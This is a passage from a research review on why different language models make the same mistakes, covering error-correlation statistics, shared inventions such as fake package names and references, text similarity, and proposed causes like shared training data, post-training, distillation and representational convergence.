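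Their measure of overlap, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items that both models fail by the number that at least one fails. This ratio rises with the models' error rates even if they err independently. Two independent models that each fail 90% of the items have an overlap of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for two that each fail 45%.

A formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* separates the effect of error rates from that of correlation. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and an error correlation of ρ, then

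joint failure rate = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The first term is the rate for independent models, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. Gorbett and colleagues also divide the correlation by the highest value possible given the two error rates. The table shows both calculations for the five most similar and five least similar pairs in the car-wash study.

| Pair | Overlap | Error correlation | Share of the highest possible correlation |
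|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.85 | 0.40 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M2.7 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 26% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.81 | 0.32 | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.7 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0, MiniMax M2.7 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Doubao Seed 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.48 | 0.23 | 67% |
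| Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.7 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.47 | 0.17 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 36% |

Without the two DeepSeek V4 models, which come from the same developer, the average error correlation is 0.20 among both the most similar and the least similar pairs. Relative to the highest possible value, the correlations are mostly higher for the Claude pairs. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 96% of the items that Claude Opus 4.7 failed, compared with 88% of all items. Claude's overlap is therefore low because it passes more items, not because its mistakes are unusual.

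These ten pairs can't establish the opposite trend either, because none includes two strong models. The results are also harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that at least one of four test models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the four, and it also helped write the requests and judge the responses during construction. All 12 models failed the same 207 final items, where their individual failure rates would predict about 16, but a set built to cause failures will contain many such items.

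The same formula explains why lower correlation often helps little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Across pairs, that share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mostly because some models made far more errors than others.

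Another apparent exception comes from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026). Forty-seven people rated how closely ten chat systems' answers to 62 questions matched reference answers. Claude and Gemini received the best ratings, and their scores across the questions were almost uncorrelated (0.12). The scores of the other eight systems had an average correlation of 0.90.

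The scores don't measure joint failure or shared mistakes. A low rating means only that an answer differs from the reference, and Aledhari and colleagues stress that such an answer may be valid. Two systems can also get the same low rating for completely different answers. Judging by these scores, the better systems have less in common, but that finding rests on a single pair.

### Successive generations of models

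No published study appears to track shared mistakes through successive generations of models from the same developers. The closest is *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), which measures agreement between models rather than shared errors. Seven models from different developers scored transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and clarity. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged only 0.52, so models can differ considerably when they rate a text instead of choosing from a list of answers.

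Boustanifar and Mansouri then had OpenAI and Google models from September 2026 score 250 of the calls on three of the measures. The earlier models were inexpensive ones available in November 2025.

| Measure | Correlation between the older models | Correlation between the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clarity of management's answers | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Share of specific words, such as names and dates | 0.37 | 0.61 |

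Agreement rose on all three measures, but two models can agree more because both have become more accurate. Greater accuracy explains at least part of the rise for the share of specific words, which a conventional program can count by a fixed rule. The OpenAI model's correlation with the program's results rose from 0.52 to 0.57, and the Google model's from 0.44 to 0.65. The newer models also counted the length of a transcript much more accurately. Sentiment and clarity have no comparable standard, so greater agreement on them could mean better judgment or a shared bias.

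For the share of specific words, the published correlations can be used to calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly the two models' scores still vary together after accounting for the program's results. It rises from 0.18 for the older pair to 0.38 for the newer one, as would be expected if their errors had become more alike. But the program also makes mistakes. If both newer models correctly count names that the program misses, their scores will differ from its results in the same way, just as two strong models can give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong when an answer key has an error.

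## Shared inventions and similar free text

The tests discussed so far had right answers that were set independently of the models. Models also agree about things that don't exist, such as imaginary scientific concepts and software that nobody has written, and they give similar replies to requests with no right answer, such as a request for a metaphor. Most of this evidence doesn't come from multiple-choice questions, so tempting wrong options can't explain it. It is hard to decide, though, how much agreement to expect by chance.

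### Questions about imaginary concepts

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) kept the answer options but used questions with no factual basis. One model wrote a four-option question about a made-up concept, treating the concept as real, and marked one option as correct. A second model then answered the question in a fresh session, with the options in random order. One question concerns the "Fractal Permeability of QuarkNodes", a physical quantity that a Llama model invented. Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families each wrote questions in 17 college subjects and answered the questions from all 13 models, including their own.

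The answering models picked the intended option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Each usually did best on questions written by itself or by a model from its own family. In a second version, the model writing the question first invented a textbook paragraph about the concept. The answering models picked the intended option 86% of the time without seeing the paragraph. These rates leave out questions that a model declined to answer. Claude 3 Opus declined more than half of the standalone questions but only 13% of those based on a paragraph.

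Some of the questions contain clues. The QuarkNodes question mentions that the quantity is directly proportional to one thing and asks how it relates to another, and the intended answer is "directly proportional" again. Zhou and colleagues tested whether simple strategies could explain the results:

- **Choosing the longest option.** For most models, the intended answer was the longest option in over half of the questions that came from a paragraph. That is still well short of 86%, and length was little help on standalone questions.
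- **Choosing the least surprising option.** Four open models calculated how likely each option was as a direct reply to the question. The likeliest option was the intended one for about a third of the standalone questions and about half of the others.
- **Human guessing.** The researchers guessed the answers to 340 questions and did about as well as the second strategy, far below the models.

The researchers shuffled the options, so their order can't explain the main results. Restoring the original order generally raised scores, by up to 10 percentage points when models answered their own questions.

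Questions were also easier for other models when the first model had already written several in a row, and when the questions were longer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models converge on a "shared imagination space" as they write. But longer questions can also contain more clues, and the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons don't establish a cause.

A version with fiction helps separate the two explanations. The questions were about details of invented stories, such as what message was hidden in a locket. Models picked the intended answer 54% of the time when there was no story and 58% when the first model had written one that they couldn't see. The jump to 86% doesn't appear with stories. A question about a textbook concept probably reveals much of the definition behind it, while the details of a story are more arbitrary. The 54% is better evidence that models prefer the same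 inventions.

Success rose with capability. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B were slightly better than the rest at answering questions that came from a paragraph, whichever model had written them. Most models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or barely above chance. But the older models may be bad at multiple-choice questions in general, and stronger models may be better at spotting clues. The human comparison is also weak, because it relied on three AI researchers guessing across 17 subjects, and an experienced exam writer might do much better. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on models released since mid-2024.

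### Invented software packages

Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and publish malicious code under it, so it matters whether different models invent the same names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different package names, and all five models invented 104 of the same names.

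These 104 names are under 5% of the distinct inventions, but they account for 42% of the times that a model mentioned a nonexistent package (2,699 of 6,363). Counting each name once therefore understates how much the models' inventions overlap, because the names that all of them invent are also the ones they repeat most.

For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of names that both invented by the number that at least one invented. The average ratio was 0.22. For two models that invented equally many names, a ratio of 0.22 means that about 36% of each model's invented names were also invented by the other. The highest ratio, 0.34, was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

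Two models can invent the same name in response to different requests, so this is not quite a rate of shared mistakes. There is also no obvious chance baseline, because package names are short and follow conventions, and two programmers guessing a tool's name might well make the same guess. Just over half of the 104 names differ from a registered name by a single edit, such as one added or changed character.

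An earlier version of the analysis shows that answer keys can be wrong for free text too. It counted a name as invented if it was missing from an older copy of the registries, and by that test all five models had invented the same 121 Python names. When Churilov rechecked them, he found that 26 came only from correct code. Python programs often refer to a package by a different name from the one used to install it, and the models had used the right one. Another three names belonged to packages that already existed. Nearly a quarter of the apparent shared mistakes were therefore correct answers.

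It is unclear whether shared inventions have become more common. Churilov cites a study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024 in which 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model. That study included many weaker open models, which invented names far more often, so its figures aren't comparable with Churilov's.

### Invented references

Scholarly references show a different pattern. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and searched for each title in three scholarly databases. A title was more likely to be real when more models gave it.

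| Number of models that gave the title | Share that matched a real publication |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

Agreement between models is therefore strong evidence that a reference exists. A follow-up check found 8 real publications among 75 references that the search had classified as invented, so some of the unmatched titles may also be real. These figures don't show what share of the invented titles recur across models.

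Invented references also vary within a single model. Naser gave each model every request three times. Of the references that a model gave only once, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. If a model rarely repeats its own invention, another model is unlikely to reproduce it.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, provide indirect support. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was a published fabrication. The models invented a reference in 55% of all responses, but rarely the published one. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrication, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the identifying numbers matched in 0.1% of cases. The study does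 not compare the models' inventions with each other.

Answer length probably explains much of the difference between packages and references. A package name may be one or two words, while a title has perhaps a dozen, so two models that invent much the same paper can word its title differently. Both studies of references would count those titles as separate inventions. Exact matching can therefore miss shared ideas in longer text.

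### Similar replies to open-ended requests

*Artificial Hivemind* looks for shared ideas in longer text by measuring similarity of meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

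The study took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from every model. Across 25 models, the average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some wording matched exactly. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a sales pitch for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

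Any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a similarity of 0.8 is less extraordinary than it looks next to the 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. *Artificial Hivemind* describes the lower figure as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from the original study's responses. They compared responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by grouping the responses' embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 name each response's main idea.

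| Pairs of responses | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas according to Claude Fable 5 | 0.70 |
| Same request, different ideas according to the embeddings | 0.72 |
| Same request, two different models | 0.71 to 0.82 |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request, but a smaller effect remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas have a similarity above 0.8, while *Artificial Hivemind* reports 61% for responses to the same request.

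That 61% comes from the part of the original study about models repeating themselves, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the similarity that remains between different models. The table gives a rough idea of it. Responses from the least similar models in the original study are about as similar as two responses with different ideas, and those from the most similar models score about 0.1 higher. The table's rows come from different sets of models and requests, so a difference of a few hundredths means little.

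The stricter baseline could also be too strict. It consists entirely of text written by language models, so if they all write in the same style, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the convergence. Only responses written by people could show whether this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The same problem affects the best-known example. *Artificial Hivemind* describes models' metaphors for time as forming two visible clusters, one about a river and the other about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models for such metaphors and dispute that there are two clusters, but they agree that the responses concentrate on one image. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, followed by a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), with some responses including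 several images. Among responses with a single metaphor, 85% used the river, so two chosen at random would both use it roughly 72% of the time. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might choose it nearly as often. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried.

The newer models do not seem to repeat themselves less. Pairs of responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.81, consistent with the original finding that this figure is usually above 0.8.

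### Does similar text predict shared mistakes?

Similar writing, such as many models choosing a river metaphor, matters for reliability only if models that write alike also give the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tests whether they do, using 38 models. Tieman and Markou collected about 190,000 responses to the 100 requests from the earlier study. For each pair of models, they compared the similarity of the responses with how far the pair's rate of shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks exceeded the chance baseline described earlier.

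They measured similarity of meaning with embeddings, and similarity of organisation with file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. The measure has four steps:

1. Compress each of two responses alone, then compress them joined end to end. The distance between them is (joint size − smaller single size) / larger single size. If each response compresses to 400 bytes and the two together to 680, the distance is (680 − 400) / 400 = 0.70. It would be close to 0 if the second response repeated the first, and about 1 if they had no patterns in common.
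2. Scramble the order of the bytes, the basic units of stored text, within each response and measure the distance again. Scrambling keeps the length and the mix of characters but destroys words, phrases and structure. Tieman and Markou repeat this 20 times.
3. For each request, use all 703 pairs of models to estimate what distance the scrambled texts predict for the originals.
4. Subtract the predicted distance from the actual one and average the result over the 100 requests. A positive score means that two models' texts are organised more differently than their length and characters would suggest.

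The subtraction can change the result considerably. The distance between Granite and Hermes is 0.675, almost the same as the 0.678 between GPT-5.6 and Grok. But length and characters alone would predict about 0.72 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second, which gives scores of −0.047 and +0.013. Granite and Hermes are therefore more alike than expected, and GPT-5.6 and Grok are slightly less alike.

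Tieman and Markou then calculated partial correlations between each measure and the excess of shared wrong answers. The first column below controls for the two models' average accuracy and the difference in their accuracy. The second also controls for the other measure. A negative value means models whose text differs more share fewer wrong answers.

| Difference between the models' responses | Accuracy held constant | Accuracy and the other measure held constant |
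|---|---|---|
| Organisation | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Meaning | −0.02 | +0.16 |

Once accuracy is held constant, difference in organisation has a modest negative correlation with shared mistakes, while difference in meaning has practically none. The correlation for organisation averages −0.22 over the ten benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. It is negative on every benchmark, but clearly different from zero on only four. Squaring the average suggests that organisation accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in shared mistakes between pairs.

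The measures of meaning and organisation have a correlation of 0.79, so little variation in meaning remains when organisation is held constant. The +0.16 therefore does not mean that models with different ideas share more mistakes.

The result also depends on how well the embeddings capture meaning. With two stronger embedding models, the −0.22 shrinks to −0.13 and −0.11. It shrinks less, or not at all, in versions that remove each model's typical level from both the text measure and the shared mistakes. This suggests that the relation depends on how two models compare, not just on what each is like separately. But the analysis does not control for developer. Two models from the same developer may write alike and make similar mistakes because they share their training, without either similarity causing the other.

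A modest correlation can still help in choosing models for a vote. Tieman and Markou selected the 200 groups of five models whose responses were organised most differently, and compared them with equally accurate groups. Under majority vote, the selected groups gave slightly more right answers than the others and fewer wrong ones (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7). Selecting groups by how much their responses differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers.

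## What makes different models err alike

Even competing developers build their models in similar ways from similar material. Researchers have proposed five causes of shared mistakes: overlapping pretraining data, similar architectures, similar post-training, distillation from one model into another, and a tendency of capable networks to represent the world in the same way. The causes are hard to separate because models that share one of these features usually share several.

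### What a shared developer or architecture adds

Kim and colleagues estimated how much more often related models give the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, error agreement is 6.6 percentage points higher if two models come from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they share an architecture, when accuracy, size and the other features are equal. Each standard deviation of difference in size lowers agreement by about 2 points. On HELM, a shared company adds 2.2 points, but the regression has no architecture term because developers often keep the architecture of proprietary models secret. In the resume ratings, a shared company raises the error correlation by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

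These effects are smaller than the above-chance agreement between models with no recorded link. Two average Hugging Face models from different companies and with different architectures agree on 39.8% of the questions they both get wrong, 27 points above the 12.7% expected if they chose at random. Sharing both a company and an architecture adds another 14 points. On HELM, unrelated models are also 27 points above chance, and sharing a company adds only 2. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something that nearly all the models have in common, or from the questions themselves.

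The two labels are also imprecise. "Company" on Hugging Face appears to include individual users, who often adapt the same base model several times. "Architecture" is the name of the software that runs the network. The label LlamaForCausalLM covers Meta's Llama models, many adaptations of them, and the Falcon3 transformers, which a different developer trained. Many pairs with the same label start from the same base model, so they share pretraining data and much of the trained network as well as its design. The 7.6 points combine the effects of all these. The published answers could be used to compare Falcon3 with Llama directly. If the two agree no more than models with different labels do, the design itself contributes little.

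### A near-identical pair with no known link

Public information can also fail to show that two models are connected. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the pair described earlier, have no public link, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The rate was lower, at 97%, for Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, although the first is known to build on the second.

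The most natural explanation is that the two models share an undisclosed origin. One company may have adapted the other's model, or both products may have run on the same model. A mix-up in the leaderboard's records would produce the same pattern. Distillation is less likely, because a student model would have to copy almost all of its teacher's errors and add almost none of its own.

One such pair hardly affects an average over 2,485 pairs. But if looser undisclosed links are common, some of the agreement between different companies' models is agreement between related models. Developers could settle individual cases by disclosing what they built a model from.

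### Misconceptions in the pretraining data

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text the way its training text does, including where that text is wrong. Suppose half of the web pages that discuss some question give the same false answer, 40% give the true one, and 10% give various other false answers. A model that has learned these proportions and always gives its most probable answer will give the common false answer every time. A second model trained on different pages with the same proportions will give the same wrong answer.

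A widespread misconception causes different models to make the same mistake. The models don't need to be trained on any of the same documents, as long as their documents make the same false claim. Measuring how many documents two training sets have in common could therefore understate how much the models' errors have a common source. When the web hardly mentions a fact, both models will probably fail on questions about it, but their wrong answers may differ because they have no common claim to repeat and each has to guess.

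Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat popular falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. If models that imitate web text better also repeat its falsehoods more reliably, that alone could make shared mistakes grow with capability. But Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly, which exaggerates its failures. Truthfulness scores also don't show whether two models tell the same falsehood.

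Later models did not simply continue this trend. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, but much better after it. Post-training can therefore suppress misconceptions that a model learned from the web, so a finished model's errors don't depend only on its pretraining data. TruthfulQA scores have also become harder to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public for years and newer models may have trained on them.

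*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* argues by elimination that web text causes the errors about writing systems that different models share. The study began with Claude alone, so it could not show whether the errors were peculiar to that model. It then added three other model families and found similar distortions in all four. Because the four companies use different architectures and training procedures, the paper concludes that the common cause must be the web text that all the models learn from. However, competing companies also use similar post-training methods, and their models may have learned from one another's outputs. The argument is incomplete unless it rules out both of these explanations.

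*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) measured how closely models' word probabilities track simple statistics during pretraining, such as the frequency of sequences of up to five words. Models of different designs and sizes went through the same phases. This fits the idea that the statistics of text shape behaviour more than the network's design does. But the phases were also consistent across training datasets, and the study measured word probabilities rather than wrong answers.

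So far, only indirect evidence suggests that pretraining data contributes to shared mistakes. A controlled experiment would pretrain many models from scratch, varying the data, the architecture and the random seed one at a time. The seed sets a network's starting values and the order in which it sees its training text. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared small models trained on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They found that which prompts a model refuses depends much more on the individual training run than on the dataset. Factual errors may not behave like refusals, so the experiment would have to be repeated with benchmark questions. If models trained on the same data with different seeds share far more wrong answers than models trained on different data, the data is a cause.

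### Similar architectures

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose attention layers relate each piece of text to every earlier piece. If this design makes some operations hard, all transformers will tend to fail on questions that require those operations. This explains why models fail on the same questions better than it explains why they give the same wrong answers, because a shared weakness doesn't necessarily lead models to the same error.

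Goel and colleagues tested the role of architecture with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier piece. They compared two models from the same developer, Falcon3 Mamba 7B and the transformer Falcon3 7B, with transformers of similar size from Meta and Mistral. The table shows CAPA, their accuracy-corrected similarity score.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
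|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that switching to an architecture like Mamba may not be enough to make models more diverse. They point out that the two Falcon models are fairly similar despite their different architectures, and suggest that training data and fine-tuning matter more than architecture.

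Their numbers can also be read as evidence that architecture affects how similar models are. If it made no difference, the two Falcon models should be about equally similar to Llama. But in all four comparisons with an outside model, Falcon Mamba is less than half as similar to that model as the Falcon transformer is. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer even resembles Llama and Mistral more than it resembles Falcon Mamba, which comes from the same developer.

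The comparison is too small to show that architecture is the reason. It includes only one Mamba model in two versions, and the two Falcon models may differ in training data as well as design. The instruction-tuned Falcon transformer is also more accurate than the Mamba version, scoring 41% against 34% in the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used. Llama 3.1 8B scores 37%. Since CAPA tends to rise with accuracy, Mamba's lower accuracy could explain part of the CAPA gap. A fair test would train both designs on the same text, with the same post-training, until they reach the same accuracy.

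### Similar post-training

Instruction tuning raised CAPA for all five pairs in the table, by a factor of 1.8 to 6.7. It raised similarity even between Mamba and the outside transformers, which differ from Mamba in both developer and architecture. The steeper rise of similarity with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, described earlier, also suggests that instruction tuning makes models err alike, though Goel and colleagues show this rise only in a plot, without slopes.

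One proposed explanation is that developers tune their models on similar instruction datasets. Many of these datasets are public, and two models that learn from the same example answers will also learn the same errors and habits. Tuning could also expose similarities that the models already had from pretraining. A base model may choose an option partly because of how the question is formatted. Once tuning makes it respond to the content, its answers depend more on what it learned in pretraining.

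A less interesting possible explanation for the rise in CAPA from base to instruction-tuned models is confidence. The full version of CAPA rises with the models' confidence even if their choices stay the same, and instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident on these tests. Repeating the comparison with only the models' chosen answers would show how much of the rise remains.

Even then, the cause could be the shared examples or post-training in general. To tell which, researchers could tune base models from two developers on the same instruction data, then tune fresh copies on unrelated data. If only the shared data makes the wrong answers match more often, the examples are responsible. The same test on invented content would help explain why most models from before ChatGPT were near chance at answering other models' imaginary questions.

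### Distillation from a common teacher

If two companies distil from the same teacher model, their student models can pick up the same errors even if everything else differs. Suppose a teacher gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each of two students independently picks up 60% of those errors. Each student then shares 120 mistakes with the teacher, and the two students share 0.6 × 0.6 × 200 = 72. If some errors are easier to pick up than others, the students will share more than 72.

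An experiment that Goel and colleagues ran to study a different question shows how often errors pass from one model to another. Four small models labelled examples for 15 language tasks, and Goel and colleagues trained three larger models on those labels. For comparison, they trained copies of the larger models on the correct labels. Each task allows only two answers, so when a larger model and the small model that labelled its training data both get a question wrong, they give the same answer.

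On new questions that the comparison copies answered correctly, the students were wrong 28% of the time if the teacher was wrong and 3% of the time if it was right. On their training examples, the students repeated 44% of the teacher's errors that the comparison copies didn't make. Not all of the 28% comes from the teacher. The questions it missed are probably harder, and Goel and colleagues found that about a tenth of a model's predictions change when it trains on a different half of the data. The students were also stronger than their teachers, whereas in commercial distillation the teacher is usually the stronger model.

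The leaderboards don't show how much distillation contributes to shared errors, because developers rarely disclose which models' outputs they trained on. If many developers learn from the same few leading models, their models could converge as they improve. This convergence would look like an effect of capability, even in comparisons that leave out pairs of models from the same developer.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released several Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. Researchers could test whether this kind of training, called distillation, makes models err alike by comparing the models' wrong answers before and after it. Error agreement could also rise because of post-training in general, so the clearest sign of distillation would be if the trained models began to share unusual errors that R1 makes and other strong models don't.

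### Similar internal representations

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks may use completely different numbers and still arrange inputs the same way, for example by placing cats near dogs and far from trucks.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that what people perceive is a shadow of an underlying reality. They give three reasons to expect this convergence:

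- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer options.
- **Larger networks.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to find it.
- **Simplicity.** Networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency grows with size.

One measure of convergence is the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common, calculated for each item in a collection. If each model lists ten neighbours and four are on both lists, the score for that item is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks had representations more similar to one another. Better language models also matched vision models more closely when the vision models processed Wikipedia images and the language models processed the captions.

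The match between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the similarity is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to translate one embedding model's representations into another's without showing it the same text represented by both. On questions like those it had trained on, its translation was closest to the correct text, out of about 8,000 candidates, between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

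On medical records, the results varied much more between pairs of models. For one pair, the translation picked out the correct record only 1% of the time. For another, GTE and Stella, it was right every time, but both build on the same earlier model, BERT, and their representations match closely even without translation. The study covers only small embedding models, which don't answer questions. Kim and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation for correlated errors, but the study doesn't measure errors.

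### Doubts about how much converges

Similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models' representations don't converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. Representations in larger models are longer lists of numbers, and some similarity measures give longer lists higher scores by chance. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 80 layers each have 6,400, so the best chance match is likely to be higher.

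Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched their images, then counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

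*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that even agreement on neighbours between image and text models drops when the collection grows from 1,024 items to millions. Agreement between models of the same kind, such as two text models, stays stable, so this objection matters less for shared mistakes among language models. The paper also reports that the trend levels off for stronger language models. If the same is true between language models, this kind of convergence could not explain errors that keep becoming more alike among the most capable models.

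*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 language models by correlating the distances between sentences in one model with the distances between the same sentences in another. The correlation averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only 0.10 over the closest pairs. Some drop is expected, because distances vary less among the closest pairs, which usually lowers correlations. Still, the models have much less in common in how they represent similar statements, and a question with a plausible wrong answer often depends on a fine distinction between such statements.

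### Do similar representations lead to the same errors?

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) uses CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, to compare the representations of 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It also compares these representations with the models' right and wrong answers on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions (from TruthfulQA).

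| Problems compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both models wrong | 0.959 |
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |

Representations were most similar when both models failed, which might suggest that similar representations cause joint failures. But they were also more similar when the models gave different answers than when they gave the same one, the opposite of what one would expect if that were true of shared mistakes. The same answers included correct ones, however. A direct test would use only problems that both models got wrong, and check whether representations were more similar when the wrong answers matched than when they differed.

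The measure itself is also doubtful here. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones in the same check, so a high score doesn't require the models to have learned anything in common. The scores could also be inflated because each representation has more than a thousand numbers while each group has at most a few hundred problems, which is one of the problems that Gröger and colleagues describe. The pattern also doesn't hold in every subject. In mathematics, representations were less similar on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89).

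Usama and Chang also found that representations were more similar in earlier layers than in later ones (average CKA of 0.875 versus 0.274). They interpret this to mean that models read a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently. If that is right, two models can have very similar representations of a question and still give different wrong answers.

### Convergence on the truth would not be enough

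Even if representations do converge, whether models make the same mistakes depends on what they converge on. If all models approached a perfectly accurate picture of the world, they would agree more because they were right more often, but there would be no particular reason for their remaining errors to match.

A simple model of numerical answers illustrates this. Suppose each model's error on a question is the sum of two independent parts, a bias that all models share and a deviation of its own:

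error = shared bias + own deviation

If the shared bias has variance B across questions and each model's own deviations have variance D, the correlation between two models' errors is

B / (B + D)

If the models converge on the truth, B is zero, so the correlation is zero however accurate they are. If they instead converge on a picture of the world with common mistakes, B stays the same while D shrinks. The table assumes a shared bias with a standard deviation of 3, so B is 9.

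| Standard deviation of own errors | Average squared error | Correlation between two models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 |

The models become more accurate from top to bottom and their errors become more alike, but their shared bias never grows. The pattern is similar in HELM, where higher accuracy comes with fewer shared mistakes but higher error agreement.

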